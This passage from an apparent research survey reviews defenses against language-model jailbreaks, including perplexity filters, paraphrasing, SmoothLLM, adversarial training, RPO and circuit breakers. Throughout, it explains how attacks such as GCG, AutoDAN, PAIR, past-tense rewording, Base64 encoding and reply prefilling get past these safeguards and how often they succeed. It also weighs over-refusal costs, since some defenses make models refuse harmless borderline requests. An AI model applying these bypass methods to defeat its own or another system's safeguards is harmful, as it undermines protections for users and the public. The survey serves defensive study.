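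To test the method, Zhu and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 AdvBench behaviors and tried it on 25 others. Their filter computed the perplexity of the suffix alone, which prevents the dilution described above but requires knowing where the suffix begins. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10 percent of about 20,000 real user prompts. The table gives the attack success rate on the 25 new behaviors, averaged over five runs.

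| Attack | Perplexity of suffix (Vicuna) | Vicuna, no filter | Vicuna, filter | Guanaco, no filter | Guanaco, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% | 96.0% | 0% |
| GCG with perplexity term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% | 87.2% | 69.6% |
| AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

The filter had no effect on AutoDAN. Its suffixes on Vicuna had a perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary user prompts was 126, so a stricter threshold would block ordinary prompts before it blocked the attack. Bringing AutoDAN's success rate below 60 percent would have required flagging more than 90 percent of ordinary prompts. The reported success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the scoring counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as a success. Zhu's team labeled 600 replies by hand and found that this method overstated success on Vicuna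 by about 10 percent.

The earlier finding that a perplexity term makes GCG ineffective does not hold for every model, as the middle row of the table shows. With the term, the attack was still weak on Vicuna, but about 70 percent of attempts on Guanaco succeeded despite the filter. Zhu's team thinks this is because Guanaco is easier to jailbreak, which leaves the optimizer more room to satisfy the filter.

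The search used no examples of handwritten jailbreaks, yet it produced some of the same tricks, such as placing the request in a fictional setting or asking for the answer in another language. The fluent suffixes also transferred better to models the attacker had no access to. Those made on Vicuna alone succeeded 58.9 percent of the time on a commercial GPT-3.5 service with its own input and output filters, compared with 12.8 percent for GCG. On GPT-4, the rates were 28.9 percent and zero.

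Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, used a different method to produce fluent jailbreaks. They started from a handwritten jailbreak, had a language model rewrite it in many ways, and improved the resulting prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and recombines parts of them. The algorithm exchanged sentences between prompts and replaced words with near-synonyms from the prompts that scored best. It scored prompts the same way as GCG, with no term for perplexity. The text stayed readable because every candidate was derived from readable text, and Liu and colleagues report that the prompts bypassed perplexity filters.

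PAIR, another attack from the same month, uses one language model to write a jailbreak and revise it over several rounds. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that a perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success rate by 32 percent across four models, but reduced GCG's to almost zero. The filter evidently flags some PAIR prompts as unusual text but lets most of them through.

Attacks that aren't readable prose can also get past these defenses. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built ArtPrompt, which replaces the words most likely to cause a refusal with ASCII art of those words. They report that it bypassed perplexity filtering, paraphrasing and retokenization. The perplexity filter may have failed because ASCII art repeats a few characters many times, which makes it easy for a language model to predict. Alon and Kamfonas had noticed a similar effect with GCG, which starts its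 search from a row of twenty exclamation marks. Prompts that still ended in that row had a perplexity below 18.

Prompt injections pose the same problem for a filter, because an instruction such as "send this file to the following address" is fluent text. Zhan and colleagues therefore set their filter's threshold to let all the original injections pass and catch only optimized strings. The filter flagged 65 percent of the injections with an ordinary GCG string attached, but about 1 percent of those with a string from the AutoDAN method of Zhu's team. The attack success rate rose from 24 to 76 percent on the Vicuna agent and from 22 to 61 percent on the Llama agent. Zhan's team also tried the genetic version, but it adapted poorly to injections, perhaps because the surrounding text was much longer than a single harmful request.

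### Rewriting the prompt

Instead of judging whether a prompt looks strange, a defender can rewrite every prompt. A paraphrase should keep the meaning of an ordinary request but lose the exact tokens that a GCG suffix depends on. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. They also tried retokenization, which leaves the text alone and changes how the model divides it. The tokenizer might split "studying", normally a single token, into "study" and "ing", for instance, which could break up the combination of tokens that the attack had found. Their results, as attack success rates, were:

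| Model | Request with no attack | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | GCG, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% |

Paraphrasing returned Vicuna and Guanaco almost exactly to their behavior without an attack. On Alpaca, it lowered the attack success rate only from 96 to 88 percent, but Alpaca complied with 95 percent of harmful requests even without a suffix. Removing the suffix can't reduce compliance below that baseline. The small improvement came from ChatGPT, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and returned its refusal instead.

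Paraphrasing lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows ordinary instructions, by around 10 percent for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15 percent for Guanaco. Part of the loss arose because ChatGPT occasionally answered the instruction instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna, given the answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. Jain's team thought that paraphrasing made most sense after a detector, so that only suspicious prompts would be rewritten and a false alarm would lead to a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

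Retokenization was less effective. The best setting reduced GCG's success rate to about 52 percent on Vicuna and Guanaco and gave no protection on Falcon. It also raised the rate at which Vicuna answered harmful requests without a suffix from 6 to 11 percent, probably because the model had learned to refuse requests in their normal tokenization and recognized them less well when the tokens were broken up. On AlpacaEval, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54 to 48 percent.

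The two defenses also received adaptive tests of very different quality. The adaptive attack on retokenization used only single characters separated by spaces, which the tokenizer can't split any further. On Vicuna it succeeded in 11 percent of cases, while ordinary GCG succeeded in 52 percent against the same defense. But the adaptive attack succeeded in only 7 percent of cases even with no defense, so it was too weak to test how strong retokenization is.

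The team proposed a two-stage attack on paraphrasing, which Zhan and colleagues later adapted. In this attack, a second optimized text makes the paraphraser output the attack string. With Llama-2 as the paraphraser and full access to its parameters, the team found a prompt that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an attack string. This was a single demonstration, with no success rate, but it showed that GCG could already defeat this defense in principle. They expected the attack to be much harder when the attacker lacks such access to the paraphraser.

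Zhan and colleagues measured how often the full attack works on agents. On the Vicuna agent with paraphrasing, strings optimized without regard to the paraphraser succeeded in 53 percent of cases, close to the 56 percent for plain injections with no defense. Strings adapted to the paraphraser succeeded in 79 percent. The 53 percent result is evidence of a limit of paraphrasing that has little to do with optimization. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so if a review contains an order to the assistant, the paraphrase contains it too. The Llama agent followed few plain injections even without a defense, so paraphrasing looked much stronger there until the strings were adapted.

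Fluent jailbreaks benefit in the same way. If a fictional setting makes a model comply, it may well still work after paraphrasing, whereas a GCG suffix almost never does.

### SmoothLLM and the majority vote

Robey and colleagues found that GCG suffixes are fragile. Without a defense, GCG succeeded in 98 percent of cases on Vicuna and about half on Llama-2. When they randomly replaced 10 percent of the characters in each suffix, the success rate fell below 1 percent. People, and often language models, can still read a sentence with a tenth of its letters wrong, so random errors should hurt the suffix more than the request.

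SmoothLLM turns this into a defense in four steps:

1. It makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly alters *q* percent of the characters in each. The changes fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defense doesn't know where a suffix might be.
2. The model replies to every copy.
3. A separate judge decides for each reply whether it is a jailbreak.
4. The system takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies on the winning side, chosen at random.

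With more than six copies and enough altered characters, GCG's success rate dropped below 1 percent on both Vicuna and Llama-2. Two copies reduced it from 98 to 14 percent on Vicuna and from 52 to 3 percent on Llama-2. Altering many characters but using few copies sometimes made the measured rate rise again. The model would reply that the question consisted of unrelated words, and the judge counted that as a jailbreak, so some of the reported successes were scoring errors.

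SmoothLLM also came with a mathematical guarantee, adapted from a technique for image classifiers. Let *α* be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defense holds if at least half of the *N* copies fail, which has the probability

$$\mathrm{DSP}=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

where DSP stands for defense success probability. Voting strengthens whichever outcome is more common. As an illustration, if each copy of an attack fails with probability 0.8, ten copies stop it 99.4 percent of the time. If each copy fails with probability 0.4, ten copies stop it only 37 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single copy would.

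The result therefore depends on *α*. To calculate it, Robey's team assumed that a suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed and works otherwise. They could then use the lengths of the prompt and the suffix to calculate the probability that at least *k* of the random changes land in the suffix.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama-2 and Vicuna with attack prompts made by GCG and PAIR. They found no number of changes at which the attacks stopped working altogether. Success rates fell gradually, and the fitted curves leveled off above zero. In one of their fits for GCG on Llama-2, the attack still succeeded about 10 percent of the time after ten characters had changed. Attacks sometimes fail after fewer than *k* changes, which makes the guarantee too cautious.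 More dangerously, they sometimes survive more than *k* changes, which makes the guarantee overstate the protection.

Their replacement assumption is only that an attack with *k* or more changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The defender measures *ε* on known attacks, and the lower bound on *α* falls as *ε* rises. In their example, with *k* = 6 and *ε* = 0.05, ten copies are typically enough for a 95 percent chance of stopping a GCG attack on Llama-2. PAIR needs a larger *k* for the same *ε*.

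This version is more honest, but neither version offers what a security engineer would call a guarantee, which is protection against every attack within stated limits. Both cover only attacks as fragile as the assumption requires, and an attacker can look for sturdier ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes.

SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it reduced the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across the four models tested, the reduction was 60 percent, the largest of any defense compared but well short of the reduction against GCG. PAIR's persuasive stories don't depend on exact spelling, so many altered copies still work, and if most of them do, the attack wins SmoothLLM's majority vote.

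Robey's team tested SmoothLLM with an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute a gradient through random character changes, so they built a substitute defense that randomized tokens instead, and optimized suffixes against it. Against the real defense, these suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This could mean that SmoothLLM is strong or that the substitute approximated it poorly. A search that needs only scores would not require a substitute, because it could average each candidate's scores over many randomly changed copies, much as Athalye's team averaged gradients to defeat randomized image defenses. The two large retests of 2025 did not include SmoothLLM, so they don't settle the question.

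The defense also makes the model less accurate. At 5 percent altered characters and twenty copies, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent for Llama-2 and from 77.4 to 71.9 percent for Vicuna, and altering more characters lowered it further. The model also has to answer every prompt *N* times. Robey's team considers this a small burden, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to make a suffix and SmoothLLM usually needs no more than twenty to stop it. That comparison understates the defender's burden, because the attacker may be able to reuse one suffix for many requests, while the defender has to run the extra queries for every prompt that anyone sends.

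### Use as baselines since 2024

Researchers still test these defenses, mostly as a minimum that a new attack or defense should beat. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that random character changes stop GCG and protect moderately against PAIR, but reduce ordinary performance too much. Its own defense keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random character changes with changes that preserve meaning. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that perplexity filters readily detect GCG but do less well against other attacks.

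The filters have also changed how people design attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint that attacks now have to meet. It also points out that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable. The threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas came from GPT-2, and the 884 that Zhu's team used came from Vicuna-13B, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which filter was stricter. *LatentBreak* (2025) presents a jailbreak and tests it against three perplexity detectors. One scores the whole prompt, and the other two use sliding windows, one with probabilities from the target model and the other with probabilities from a different model.

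*Someone Hid It* (2026) measures perplexity in a related setting, attacks on search systems that use language models to retrieve documents. The attacker alters one document in a collection of about 50,000. The alteration raised the document's perplexity in every case, but most altered documents still ranked below the hundred originals with the highest perplexity, and none ranked above all the originals. A filter that removed the hundred documents with the highest perplexity would usually discard a hundred genuine documents and miss the altered one.

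## Refusals taught by safety training

The filters and rewriting steps of 2023 acted on prompts before they reached the language model and left the model unchanged. If a harmful prompt gets past them, the only protection left is the model's own refusal, which developers train into it. A trained refusal needs no extra queries and doesn't depend on attack text looking strange. But it has to work on requests worded in ways the developer never anticipated, and most attacks on it have used such wording.

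### How a model learns to refuse

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers first train it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, in preference training, people or another model compare replies to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the language model to favor the kind of reply they preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. Some developers also add adversarial examples, which are attack prompts paired with refusals.

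No training set can include every wording of every harmful request, so all these methods rely on the model to generalize from a limited number of examples.

Jain and colleagues tried a faster version of adversarial training in 2023. GCG was too slow to run at every training step, so they mixed harmful prompts from an existing red-teaming collection into the ordinary instructions used for fine-tuning. They did this with LLaMA-7B and with Alpaca-7B, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Harmful prompts made up a fifth of the mix at first, and a tenth or a twentieth in later trials. The models refused plain harmful requests slightly more often, especially when training started from Alpaca, but GCG still succeeded in about 95 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent on ordinary Alpaca. The added prompts contained no optimized suffixes, and the small increase in refusals didn't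 carry over to prompts that had them.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why refusals fail. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt on which these goals conflict. The conflict is visible in the objective behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. In simplified form, training maximizes

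$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here *r* is the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, *π* is the model in training, and *π*₀ is the same model before this stage. KL measures how much their outputs differ, *D* is the original training text, and *β* and *γ* are weights. Only the reward can favor a refusal that the earlier model would not have given. The other two terms keep the model close to its earlier behavior, so even safety training trades off safety against preserving that behavior.

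One attack that exploits this conflict asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and ordinary text rarely contains a refusal after such an opening. GCG uses automatic search to elicit the same kind of opening. When Wei and colleagues tested the agreement phrase on GPT-4, the attack succeeded on 22 percent of harmful requests, compared with only 6 percent when they replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting. Another attack gave the model rules against the usual wording of a refusal. It succeeded on 25 percent of requests, and on none when the rules were reversed. The comparisons support the explanation because the prompts in each pair had nearly the same form.

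The other reason is mismatched generalization. A model's original training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so it can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse. One example is requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. These succeeded 34 percent of the time against GPT-4, which had learned to read Base64, but only 3 percent of the time against the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't understand them.

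To test the two ideas, Wei's team tried dozens of attacks on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. The team labeled the replies by hand and counted an attack as successful if the reply addressed the harmful request, even if the information in it was poor. The most successful attacks combined several simple tricks. The best combination worked on 94 percent of the requests on GPT-4, and another worked on 84 percent on Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The team then tried its three best attacks on 317 new requests that neither model would answer when asked plainly. At least one of the three worked on 96 percent of these requests on GPT-4 and 99 percent on Claude.

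Claude v1.3 also showed the limits of training against a known attack. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the test failed. Claude even refused a harmless question posed as role play. But requests encoded in Base64 still succeeded 38 percent of the time, and the combined attacks succeeded more often.

Wei's team argued that making models larger would not solve either problem, since a larger model has the same conflicting objectives and more abilities for safety training to cover. Mazeika and colleagues later found some support for this in HarmBench, where they ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and found no relationship between size and robustness within a model family. Robustness varied much more between families, which suggests that the training procedure matters more than size.

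The evidence for the two reasons is still indirect, because Wei's team couldn't inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers don't fully understand. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to combined attacks as a test of mismatched generalization. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because its safety training didn't cover the combination.

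### A change of tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a much smaller change to harmful requests than Base64 encoding. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each request as a question about how people had done the same thing in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4, acting as judge, found at least one reply harmful. They repeated the test with questions about the future.

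| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Some of the increase comes from repeated attempts, but a single past-tense rewording succeeded on GPT-4o 57 percent of the time. The measured rates also depend on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the past-tense rate was 65 percent on GPT-4o and 25 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but direct requests almost never succeeded on either model, whichever judge was used.

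Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more refusals of hypothetical or future-oriented requests, or that models treat questions about history as less harmful. They didn't test either explanation. The attack worked less well on requests for harassment, disinformation or sexual content, probably because those requests still contained obvious warning words. It was also less effective on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem glorifying a particular event. Earlier research had found that refusal training carries over from one language to another, so its failure to carry over across tenses was hard to predict.

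Developers can fix this particular gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They varied the proportion of refusals by adding ordinary conversations to the training set. To check for excessive refusals, they counted how many of 100 harmless requests on similar topics the model refused.

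| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense ASR, 20 attempts | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Cutting the attack success rate from 74 to 24 percent may justify refusing 6 percent of borderline requests. Stopping the attack completely meant refusing more than a fifth of those requests, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more training data would improve the balance. The test used the same trick as the training examples, so its results don't show how the model would respond to a different trick.

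### R2D2, trained on attacks that kept changing

The image classifiers that had resisted attacks best were trained on attacks computed against the current version of the model. Mazeika and colleagues applied this approach to language models with R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), released with HarmBench in February 2024.

The main obstacle was that GCG was slow, taking about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2's training therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them gradually. At each training step, it drew eight prompts from the pool, ran five steps of GCG on each against the current model, and updated the model. It replaced a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. The run took 500 steps and 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Making eight new attacks from scratch at every step would have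 taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

For an attack prompt *x* with the agreeable opening *t* that GCG wants, the model minimized

$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)\;+\;\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}$$

where *f*_θ is the probability that the model gives to a text. The first term makes the agreeable opening less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. The last is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which preserves the model's usefulness.

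GCG succeeded against R2D2 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent against Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2 percent against the 13B version. Mazeika and colleagues called this the best robustness to GCG of any defense built into a model. Only those two Llama-2 models resisted attacks better on average across all of HarmBench. R2D2 also resisted every attack better than Zephyr-7B, a model with similar training but no adversarial step. R2D2 scored 6.0 on a test of conversation, half a point below a comparable Mistral model.

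The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes the attack prompts. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that general robustness might require training on several kinds of attack.

### Attacks fitted to each model's weak point

Two months later, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), from the Swiss university EPFL, attacked R2D2 and more than a dozen other models in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They used 50 requests from AdvBench and reported a 100 percent success rate on nearly all the models. They adapted the attack to each model but not to each request.

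Most of the attacks began with a handwritten template that specified how the model should structure its reply. Where necessary, the attack added a suffix and improved it by random search. The search changed a few tokens at a time and kept any change that made the reply more likely to open with a word of agreement. It needs only the probability of that word, not gradients. For harder requests, the search could start from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one.

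| Model | Attack before adaptation | ASR | What the adapted attack used | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Template, search, reused suffixes | 12% | Examples of unsafe replies in the prompt, then search | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | Template, search | 50% | Suffixes that had worked on easier requests | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Template | 0% | A new template, search and reused suffixes | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Suffixes made on GPT-4 | 0% | Control over the start of Claude's reply | 100% |
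| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Suffixes made on GPT-4 | 96% | Control over the start of Claude's reply | 100% |

Knowing how R2D2 was trained helped attackers break it. Mazeika and colleagues had trained it only on attacks that consisted of a request followed by an optimized suffix, the same structure as the standard attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead gave the model an example of an unsafe reply to imitate. This alone succeeded 90 percent of the time, and adding random search raised the rate to 100 percent. The same prompt was less effective on models such as Llama-2-Chat, so a tester who used one standard attack on every model could easily have missed R2D2's weakness. The past-tense attack succeeded on 98 percent of requests to R2D2, though the model answered 23 percent of them even when asked directly.

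R2D2 had therefore learned to resist attacks built like GCG. In HarmBench's own tests, PAIR had already achieved an attack success rate of 48 percent and TAP 61 percent, so the 5.9 percent for GCG understated what an attacker could achieve. Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal states, are one attempt to make protection depend less on the form of the prompt.

For the commercial models, API features mattered more. OpenAI returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough for random search. These probabilities varied slightly between identical queries, which made the search less efficient but did not stop it. The full attack had a 96 percent success rate on GPT-4 Turbo, and the template alone worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic didn't return probabilities, but it let API users write the first words of Claude's reply, and starting the reply with an agreement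 made any search unnecessary. People using an ordinary chat window can't do this, so the 100 percent success rate on Claude 3 Opus applies to attackers with API access. On several other Claude models, suffixes made on GPT-4 worked almost as well.

The team counted a request as successful if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave any attempt the top score of 10 out of 10. The team read all the replies and found that GPT-4 had given several undeserved top scores to replies from Claude 2.1. This model was the hardest of the Claude series to break and took up to 100 restarts, so the reported attack success rate of 100 percent is probably too high. Three other judges gave nearly perfect success rates in almost all cases. Even a top score doesn't guarantee that the reply would help someone cause harm.

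Judges can also create false differences between models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first scored replies by looking for refusal phrases, and the ASR was 16.8 percent for Llama-3-8B and 40.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model judged the content of the replies instead, the rates were 17.2 and 18.4 percent. The phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so dozens of refusals with curly apostrophes were counted as successful attacks. Niloy and Rahaman hadn't yet checked the second judge against human labels, but the apostrophe error is enough to discredit the original gap.

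### RPO, a protective text added to the prompt

Retraining a model is expensive, and only someone with access to its parameters can do it. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, tried to get some of the benefits of adversarial training by optimizing a short text that the developer adds after the user's input. Their method, RPO, uses much the same search as GCG but looks for tokens that make a refusal more likely:

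$$\min_{p}\;\mathcal L^{\text{safe}}(\tilde x,\,p)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \tilde x=\operatorname*{argmin}_{x'\in\mathcal A(x)}\mathcal L^{\text{adv}}(x',\,p)$$

Here *p* is the protective text, and 𝒜(*x*) is the set of jailbroken versions of a harmful request *x*. The loss 𝓛^adv is low when the model is likely to comply, and 𝓛^safe is low when it is likely to refuse. In each round, the procedure picks the jailbreak that works best against the current protective text, then changes the text to resist it.

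In practice, the attack set 𝒜 contained three kinds of jailbreak: GCG, PAIR and a set of handwritten prompts. Zhou and colleagues optimized RPO's 20-token text on Llama-2-7B with 25 requests, then tested it against the same three kinds of attack on JailbreakBench. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 50 to 6 percent. On Llama-2-7B, the success rates of all three attacks fell to zero, though none had exceeded 4 percent without RPO. The handwritten prompts still succeeded 70 percent of the time on Vicuna, down from 79 percent.

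HarmBench was a harder test because it added four unfamiliar attacks and a wider range of requests. The average attack success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2 to 15.7 percent in this test. PAIR's rate fell from 33.8 to 31.2 percent, although the optimization had included PAIR. The protection evidently depended on the test requests as well as the method of attack.

Zhou and colleagues also tested RPO against attackers who could optimize with the protective text in place. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16 to 20 percent and GCG's from 0 to 1 percent, and neither attack succeeded on Llama-2. In the 2025 retest, Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO on HarmBench and succeeded 98 percent of the time with reinforcement learning and 96 percent with a gradient attack. They saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with RPO and without it. Given the 98 percent success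 rate, the protective text can't have lowered the reinforcement learning attack's final success rate by more than 2 points, though it could have made the attack slower.

The mathematical analysis published with RPO offers little reassurance about new attackers. It guarantees only that the protective text doesn't increase the ASR on the requests and attacks used to optimize it. Its bound for unfamiliar attacks includes the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the one used in training. Zhou and colleagues explain that protection may weaken as this probability rises, but the printed formula has the opposite sign, which implies more protection against stronger attackers.

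### Models that reason first, and the cost of an attack

The results so far come mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI trained them to consider in this reasoning whether a request was acceptable under its usage policies. Reasoning might help a model recognize a disguised request that a fixed habit of refusing certain wordings would miss.

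The past-tense attack still worked on both models. With 20 attempts, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an ASR of 78 percent on o1-preview and 84 percent on o1-mini, compared with 2 and 3 percent for direct requests. Under the other language-model judge, the attack's ASR was 50 percent on each model. In the successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often flagged the request as possibly harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about the past. The replies tended to be less useful to an attacker than those of earlier models, an improvement that does not show up in an ASR that records only success or failure. For example, a model might explain how to write a certain kind of article without producing one.

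An input filter separate from the models' training blocked an average of 78 percent of direct requests to the o1 models, but only 27 percent of the same requests rephrased in the past tense.

In the review *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that modern models often refuse plain harmful requests better than earlier ones did, but carefully constructed attacks still get through. They argue that a defense should therefore get credit only for what it adds to the model's own refusals. In their experiments with nine attacks, the benefit of added defenses varied greatly between models and attacks, and some defenses caused many more refusals of harmless requests. An agent's final answer could also look safe after its plan or tool use had already become unsafe. The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the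 results are weak evidence about the refusals of the largest commercial systems.

These studies also don't establish whether attacks have become harder to carry out, though particular attacks do stop working. In 2024, GCG suffixes made on Vicuna succeeded on 47 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1 percent of requests to GPT-4o, as judged by Llama-3 70B. An attacker who relied on old suffixes would have concluded that GPT-4o was almost secure. Yet changing the tense of a request worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and making the change took one query to a cheap model.

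To find out whether that has changed for the models of 2025 and 2026, testers would need to have equally skilled attackers target successive models and record how many queries and hours they needed for a first success on each. A success rate after a fixed number of attempts isn't enough, because two models may both reach 100 percent even if one fails on the first attempt and the other only after a week of expert work.

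## Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal states

R2D2 had failed against prompts unlike those in its training. In June 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues) proposed a defense meant to work whatever the prompt looked like. Zou was also the lead author of the GCG paper, and another member of the team had helped break R2D2. The team reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, however the attacker words the request. If training makes those states useless for writing the answer, the defender doesn't need to predict the attack.

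### How the training works

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its representation or hidden state. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the arrow's direction carries much of the meaning. Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to refuse but leaves intact the states that produce harmful answers, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use them.

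Zou and colleagues train on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which they had a model without safety training write. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. During training, they compare the changing model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$\mathcal L_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,\mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_r=\big\|\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-\mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

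$$\mathcal L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal L_r$$

Here *x*ₛ is a harmful text, *x*ᵣ is a text from the retain set, and rep is the representation in the original model or the one with circuit breakers (cb). The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so minimizing 𝓛ₛ turns the harmful states away from their original direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so this loss stops turning them once they reach a right angle to that direction. 𝓛ᵣ is the distance that harmless states have moved, which training keeps small. The weights depend on the training step *t* out of *T*. All the weight is on 𝓛ₛ at the start, and the two losses count equally at the end. The constant *α* sets the overall scale.

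Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, so a training text that began with such a request might not produce the internal states Zou and colleagues wanted to change. They found it practical to delete the requests and keep the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training wouldn't damage the model's existing refusals.

The method, called representation rerouting, acted on layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on a single A100 GPU, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2. A model with circuit breakers often responds to an attack with gibberish instead of a polite refusal.

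### The original results

Zou's team tested the method on HarmBench with plain requests and nine attacks. The table shows the results for plain requests and four of the attacks, and the average over all ten tests. It includes R2D2 for comparison.

| Test | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
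| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of ten | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

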